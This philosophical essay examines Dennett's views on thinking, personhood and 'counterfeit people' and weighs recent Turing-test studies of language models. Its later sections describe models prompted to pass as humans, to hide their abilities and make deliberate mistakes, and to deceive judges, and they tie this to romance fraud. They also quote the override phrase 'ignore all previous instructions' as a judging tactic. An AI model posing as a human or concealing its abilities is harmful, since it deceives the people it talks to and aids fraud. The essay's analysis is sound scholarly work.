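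Neither argument settles whether a system has higher-order desires, since a diary isn't a desire and someone confused about emojis can still want to be a better person. Dennett accepted the rule that one should ascribe the simplest beliefs and desires that account for the behaviour, which suggests what better evidence would look like. People often write sentences like "I wish I were less eager to please", so there is a much simpler explanation than a higher-order desire when a chatbot writes one. A simpler explanation would be less plausible if an agent noticed over several weeks that it kept flattering people, tried to reason itself out of the habit, and changed. The agent's reasoning would have to cause the change, though. Dennett didn't count changing one's desires by a method like taking a pill, and having an engineer retrain the model seems even further from what he had in mind.

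The distinction between thinkers and persons also becomes less helpful to Dennett as machines improve. The judge in an unrestricted test can spend an afternoon asking a machine what it would rather not want, or trying to argue it out of something. A machine with nothing like higher-order desires would presumably slip up. If it never did, anyone taking the intentional stance should credit it with those desires, and Dennett denied that any further test could settle whether it *really* had them. So a machine that counts as a thinker by his 1985 argument might well count as a person too. He doesn't seem to have drawn this conclusion, and he had some grounds to resist it. Desires about one's own desires show up in what someone does over months, and an afternoon's talk may not reveal whether a machine would keep a resolution or had nothing to lose by breaking one, like the robot in his 2019 argument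 about contracts.

### The imitation wine

Dennett's comparison with money raises a separate problem. A forged banknote is a forgery even if no one could tell it from a real one under a microscope, because whether a note is real depends on who printed it. Dennett had insisted that whether something has a mind doesn't depend on its origin in this way.

In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) reviewed the reasons people give for thinking that a conscious robot is impossible. One is that only something born, not manufactured, could be conscious. He called this sort of view "origin chauvinism", the belief that a thing's origin gives it some mystic difference in value. As an example, he wrote that a perfect imitation of Château Plonque, an imaginary wine, is "exactly as good a wine as the real thing, counterfeit though it is".

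Dennett did not want to abolish wine labels. He thought courts could properly enforce such distinctions to protect "rights growing out of historical processes", as long as nobody mistook them for differences in the wine. He then imagined an atom-for-atom copy of the reader, "an artifactual counterfeit of you". The copy might have no legal claim to the reader's belongings and might not deserve the reader's punishments, but he thought it preposterous to deny that it would be a conscious person, as genuine as anybody else.

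In 1994 Dennett could therefore call a copy of you both a counterfeit and a genuine person in the same sentence. The copy is a counterfeit of *you*, just as the wine is a counterfeit of Château Plonque but still perfectly good wine. In this sense, "counterfeit" describes what someone is passing a thing off as and leaves its other qualities open. A chatbot is then a counterfeit if it poses as a human, whatever goes on inside it, but not if it is labeled as a chatbot.

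His 2023 wording doesn't fit this reading perfectly. He wanted watermarks that would "scream FAKE!", which suggests that a marked machine would still be a fake, and his reply to Sommers was about what LLMs are, not how anyone presents them. He probably meant both that the machines were posing as people and that they weren't people. Of the two kinds of false coin that Worstall distinguished, they resemble the kind made of cheap metal and stamped with the king's head.

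One reader arguing on Masley's blog thought the essay's language was too severe for a dispute about labels. Because Dennett wants criminal penalties and writes of the most dangerous artifacts in history, the reader felt he must be making a claim about what the machines are. But the severity can come from the harm he expects. Courts punish people who sell mislabelled medicine because of what it does to patients, and they don't need a theory of what medicine is to do so. Danaher agrees that much of Dennett's worry would remain even if artificial people equalled human ones in every important respect.

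Dennett himself answers the charge of inconsistency in his reply to Sommers. The other two defences are reconstructions. They use things he said, but connecting those statements is an interpretation. The defence about restricted tests combines his 1985 standard with his 2023 phrase about digital environments, and the one about labels applies his 1994 remarks about wine and duplicates to an essay he wrote in 2023.

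### Four cases

The three defences give different verdicts on different machines, so it helps to try them on particular cases.

| Case | Does it think? | Is it a person? | Does it pose as a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that says it is an AI | Open, if it has passed only restricted tests | No, if Dennett's reply to Sommers still holds | No |
| The same chatbot posing as a human | Open, for the same reason | No, on the same condition | Yes |
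| A crude bot that fools someone for one message | No reason to think so | No | Yes |
| A machine that meets all six conditions but hides its origin | Yes | Yes, as nearly as any human is | Yes |

Dennett would tolerate a chatbot that is open about being a machine but prosecute the makers of one disguised as a person. The two are the same machine, so only the disguise, and nothing about the machine's mind, can explain the difference in treatment. His proposed law therefore makes most sense as a law about presentation, whatever he thought about the personhood of LLMs.

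The crude bot might send the text "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone, this is my new number." Nobody thinks it has a mind, and it would fail at the first question. It is still a counterfeit person if "counterfeit" refers to how something presents itself, and it can still empty a bank account. This doesn't contradict Dennett's theory of mind, because he never held that fooling one worried parent was enough to show thinking.

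A machine that meets all six of Dennett's conditions for personhood is a much harder case. Dennett didn't think that meeting them guarantees personhood. He regarded them as an ideal that humans only approach, and thought that any pass mark would be arbitrary. But he could hardly count humans as persons and exclude this machine. It would then be a real person and a counterfeit human, so "counterfeit person" would be the wrong name for it. On his 1994 view, a court could take the machine's history into account, perhaps in an inheritance dispute, but no one would be entitled to treat it as inferior.

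If a machine were a person, requiring it to disclose that it is a machine would also be awkward. The people it talks to have an interest in knowing what it is, but a law that forces some persons to declare their origins whenever they speak has ugly precedents. Dennett opened his 1976 essay by writing that the reader was "probably" a human being, and joked that anyone who took offence at the "probably" was guilty of "a sort of racism".

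Dennett's answer was that nobody should build such a machine. In 2019 he told the philosopher Henry Shevlin, in *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, that he had some early thoughts about the political and legal work of preventing human-level AI. He explained, "Smart tools, we can control. Artificial colleagues, we can't." This reason applies whether the colleagues are fake or real, and it may even be stronger if they are real. If somebody built one anyway, the penalties in his essay would fall on its makers, and it wouldn't follow that anybody was entitled to switch it off.

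### What Dennett changed his mind about

Dennett's late introduction to Turing's paper still defends the logic of the test, and he can warn about counterfeit people without lowering the test's standard or retracting his view of what passing it shows. In 1976 he had already argued that communication works only if hearers have good reason to trust speakers, and that lying works only "against a background of truth-telling". His 2023 *Atlantic* essay applies the same idea to a world in which machines produce much of the conversation.

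His view of the timing did change. In the 2019 interview with Shevlin, he said that conscious robots were possible but "not on the near horizon". He compared the gap between a genuinely intelligent agent and Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to roughly the gap between Watson and an abacus. He later admitted to Tufts Now that LLMs had surprised him. Machines had become good at conversation far sooner than he expected, though being good at conversation isn't the same as passing the unrestricted test.

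He also stopped thinking that trying to pass the test was harmless. In his 2008 foreword to the book by Epstein and colleagues, he wrote that Turing "would be quite delighted with the results" of the chatbot contests. By 2019 he suspected that Turing's idea had led engineers into a trap, and by 2023 he wanted prison sentences for making counterfeit people. The change is less abrupt than it looks, because he had worried about people overrating computers since 1985, and because Loebner Prize judges knew that some contestants were programs and had volunteered to look for them, unlike people answering messages on a dating app.

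## What the language model experiments show by Dennett's standards

### The experiment on Dennett himself

Dennett was the human in one of the first careful experiments of this kind. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as free will, God and whether a robot could have beliefs, and collected four answers to each from the model. They discarded model answers that were too short but did not select for quality. Participants saw all five answers to each question and had to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

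The researchers expected experts on Dennett to get at least 80 per cent right, but the 25 experts got 51 per cent. A group of 302 readers of a philosophy blog, most of them with graduate degrees in the subject, got 48 per cent. Another 98 people, recruited online, most of whom didn't know who Dennett was, were asked to pick out the "actual human philosopher". They got 24 per cent, close to what guessing would produce.

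Experts picked out Dennett's real answer least often on the question about robots. He had replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts chose this answer. Eleven chose one of the model's answers, according to which some existing robots had beliefs and desires. Several people thought Dennett's real answer conflicted with his early work, and he later wished he had added a sentence about chess computers, which he did regard as very limited agents.

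The model also wrote things Dennett would never have said. One of its answers called it very unlikely that chimpanzees can suffer and compared treating animals well to treating a stone well. The experts rated that answer 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett. They also had some help from a clue unrelated to philosophy. Dennett called his colleagues David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames, and the experts did best on the two questions where those names came up.

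Schwitzgebel and colleagues wrote that their experiment was not a Turing test, because nobody could ask a follow-up question. They assumed that the experts would have detected the model in a real conversation. They added that passing off such text as a living person's words would arguably be counterfeiting, and credited the idea partly to an interview Dennett gave in 2022, a year before his *Atlantic* essay.

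### Tests with live conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) let the judges ask the questions. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each of the 1,023 games, a judge chatted with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was the human.

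The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check, since judges who couldn't spot it probably weren't trying. Every language model received instructions to convince the judge that it was human and some background information, such as recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt telling them to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

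*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the final version of the study, adds 396 games that lasted 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
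| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | not tested |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | not tested |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | not tested |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do no better than chance at picking out the human. All three models with the persona prompt passed. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time overall, so they would have been right that often if they had reversed every verdict. In a strict sense, then, they could tell it from a human but mislabelled the two. Jones and Bergen answer this objection by saying that some real people also come across as more human than others.

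*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. The researchers followed Turing's instructions more closely, putting judges and contestants in separate rooms at a New Zealand university and setting no time limit. Of the 37 judges, 36 identified the machine, which was GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers also ran Turing's original party game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges were right. Turing had asked whether the judge would go wrong as often with the machine as with the man, and in this study judges did so far less often with the machine.

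Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, since their own judges took about 14 minutes on average. But in their data, game length had no detectable effect on accuracy, and all four judges who decided within five minutes were correct. GPT-5 and LLaMa also passed at 15 minutes.

The choice of model and the prompt seem more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was told to write in formal language, use no more than two sentences, and make frequent grammatical mistakes, which would be an odd way for a student to chat. GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, also did badly in San Diego when it wasn't given a persona. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Neither tested anything newer than GPT-5, so their scores don't measure the models people use now.

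### Four questions each

The San Diego judges could choose their topics, as Dennett's unrestricted test requires, and some typed nonsense to see what would happen. But they had very little time. A typical five-minute conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge. A machine that guessed at questions like the one about the parade permit would get four right once in 16 tries. In the 15-minute games, judges sent about eleven messages, and a machine would guess that many answers correctly only about once in 2,000 tries.

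Few judges asked that sort of question. In the five-minute games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk about the day or the witness's job, and half touched on opinions, feelings or humour. Only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and most of these games were friendly conversation.

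The judges also weren't especially skilled or motivated. They got no feedback between rounds, and Jones and Bergen leave expert judges, practice, and rewards for correct answers to later studies. The New Zealand study removed the time limit but excluded computer scientists and philosophers from judging, because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. So none of these experiments was the unrestricted test, and by Dennett's standards the passes don't show that the models think.

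Asking for a harder test would be moving the goalposts if no machine could ever satisfy the critics. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, points out that a test can be absurdly hard as well as too easy. If experts have unlimited time and detection software, and need only beat 50 per cent, they will probably always find some quirk that separates machines from people. A friendly visitor from another planet would fail as well. Dennett could accept that, because he never thought that failing the test showed a lack of thought. But people who defend his test should say in advance what would count as passing. A fair starting point would be several hours with judges who know where language models go wrong and who win money for catching one.

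### Does the quick-probe assumption hold?

A machine that could do little except chat would refute the quick-probe assumption if it passed the unrestricted test. ELIZA was the only such machine in the San Diego experiments, and it failed. The models that passed have very broad abilities. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), Bergen said that AI can answer many questions "faster and more accurately than people can". The comparison to a school that drilled its pupils for the inspector therefore fits these models poorly. Their makers trained them on text about nearly every subject, and they became useful for many tasks besides conversation.

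Rapaport lists 18 requirements for human intelligence and thinks language models don't meet many of them, such as making plans they will carry out themselves, remembering earlier conversations and caring whether what they say is true. He admits that such lists date quickly, and parts of his already have. Models now work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and some keep records of past conversations. People still dispute whether any model cares about truth. Even if Rapaport were right about the whole list, it wouldn't refute Dennett, because a judge could ask about everything on it in an afternoon.

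The scores at the bottom of the table are more awkward, because judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often even though GPT-4o can do far more. In these short games, a judge could infer very little about a machine's other abilities from how human it seemed. Some judges took ELIZA for human because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. PARRY's judges had been similarly generous.

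Ignorance can also now count as evidence that a witness is human. Dennett exposed CYRUS in the 1980s by asking a simple question it couldn't answer, but in San Diego, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided that a witness was human because it *didn't* know something. Turing foresaw part of this when he suggested that a machine playing the game should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. To pass now, a model has to hide the abilities that would give it away. That could be a sign of more intelligence if the model worked out for itself which ones to hide.

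### What the persona prompt changed

GPT-4.5 had to be told how to pass as human. Judges took it for the human in 36 per cent of games when it had only the basic prompt, and in 73 per cent when the prompt also gave it a persona. The model and nearly everything it knew stayed the same. A few lines about slang and shyness can't have doubled its intelligence, so the higher score must have another cause.

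Jones and Bergen say the Turing test measures humanlikeness. More exactly, the score reflects how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person and how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. In 1950, a machine would have struggled to seem human mainly because it lacked intelligence, so testing whether it seemed human was a fair test of its intelligence. But today's judges mostly explained their verdicts by how a witness wrote or how the conversation flowed.

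Jones and Bergen don't accept that the models won by simple tricks alone, because a machine could win a game only by seeming more human than an actual person. This is a fair point, but the contest was uneven. The researchers had tried five prompts on seven models and kept the combinations that worked best, while the human competitors had no script. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the humans would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

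Temtsin and colleagues compare such personas with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its gaps. The organisers of a 2014 event said it had passed the Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues were discussing an earlier prompt, used in a two-person version of the test, which told the model to be sassy, not very knowledgeable and bad at maths.

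In the UC San Diego article, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Some of the credit for passing the test therefore belongs to the people who wrote the prompt, much as the credit for Block's table machine would belong to its writers. Unlike that machine, GPT-4.5 composed its own replies.

### Butterflies

Schwitzgebel uses monarch and viceroy butterflies to explain why copied signs are poor evidence. Monarchs are toxic, and birds that have learned this also avoid viceroys, which look similar. A monarch's wings are good evidence that it is toxic. A viceroy has similar wings *because* of their effect on birds, and anyone who knows this can't infer from the wings that the viceroy is toxic. It may be, but showing that would take other evidence.

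Schwitzgebel argues that sensible talk is a good sign of consciousness in humans because the two go together in us. Engineers built language models to produce text that resembles human text, so that readers would take it as meaningful. We should therefore expect the resemblance whether or not the models are conscious. He claims only that this removes a reason for believing they are conscious, not that it shows they aren't.

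The argument fits GPT-3 well, because GPT-3 learned only to imitate the patterns in human writing. It fits AlphaGo less well, because AlphaGo became a champion at the board game Go by playing against itself, and was learning to win rather than to look like a Go player. Current chatbots are in between, because their makers also train them to be correct and helpful, but Schwitzgebel thinks imitation still best explains why they sound human.

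Dennett's 1985 argument was about thinking, which Schwitzgebel treats separately. He thinks it is partly a matter of convenience whether we say that a robot "thinks" the pills are in the drawer. Still, a model playing a persona fits Schwitzgebel's description of a mimic almost perfectly, since it uses slang for its effect on judges.

Dennett's side has a good reply that some signs are too demanding to copy without having the real thing. A machine that imitated a pocket calculator so well that it got every sum right would be a calculator. A bird can't ask a butterfly follow-up questions, but if a judge can ask about anything, the easiest way to keep giving sensible answers may be to have the abilities that normally produce them. Training on text can also push a model toward having those abilities, since predicting the last line of a physics solution is much easier for a model that can do the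 physics.

Rapaport also replies that nobody examines a colleague's neurons before deciding that she is intelligent, so he sees no reason to count a machine's inner workings against it if its output is good enough. This misses part of Schwitzgebel's point. We know how the models came to talk as they do, and that is relevant even if we never look inside them.

The first reply succeeds for abilities if the questioning is hard enough, but it is much weaker for consciousness unless one accepts Dennett's argument against zombies. It hardly helps the models that passed in San Diego, because imitating a person for four messages about somebody's weekend is much more like copying a wing pattern than passing a physics exam. The GPT-3 model of Dennett had his voice but sometimes got his opinions badly wrong, which shows how far surface imitation can go on its own.

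### Being taken for intelligent

Rapaport thinks the nature of intelligence matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. He compares this to a televised cooking contest, where a dish wins because the judges like it and there is no independent standard of cooking. In *Why I still think Turing’s insight matters* (2025), SelfAwarePatterns similarly takes Turing to be asking whether a machine could convince most of us that it thinks.

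Rapaport's practical reason is that people act on what they accept. When he searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, he read in an AI-written summary that Grier was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. He was impressed until he checked and found that the professor was a different man with the same name. No Turing test result would have made the summary more reliable.

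Rapaport is right about the consequences of acceptance, and Dennett's warning about counterfeit people relies on the same fact. But acceptance is a bad guide to intelligence, as ELIZA's score of 23 per cent shows. Rapaport deals with this by separating credulous judges from incredulous ones, who look for planning, memory and the rest of his list, and he urges everyone to be more incredulous. But an incredulous judge needs some idea of what intelligence involves, so Rapaport still has to answer the question he set aside. Dennett's intentional stance has the advantage that someone who takes a machine for a thinker can turn out to be wrong, because the machine may not do what a thinker would do next.

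### A game about lying

Jones and Bergen also treat their scores as a measure of how well a model can deceive, and they cite Dennett's 2023 essay on the dangers of such deception. Jones told UC San Diego, "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models". Each time a machine won, a person had mistaken it for a human.

On this reading, most of the faults that made the experiments poor tests of thinking no longer matter. Messages on a dating app are short too, and the people who read them aren't trained interrogators. In one way the judges' task was easier than the public's, because they knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and could compare them side by side, while someone who gets a message from a stranger usually has no such warning.

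Dennett had said that understanding the trick gives little protection, and the results are consistent with this. Judges who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting them. None of the experiments recruited AI experts, who might do better. The most accurate judges were those who typed gibberish or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics worked or whether sharper people happened to use them. Either way, it would be unpleasant to test one's own family like this, and Dennett had worried about that kind of harm.

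The persona prompt is weak evidence about a model's intelligence because people had to write it, but it still matters for fraud because a swindler can write one too, or copy one that works. Jones says it is "relatively easy" to make these models indistinguishable from humans, but he means in conversations of five or 15 minutes. A romance fraud can go on for months before anybody asks for money. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or several hours to find out how well a model could keep up the deception.
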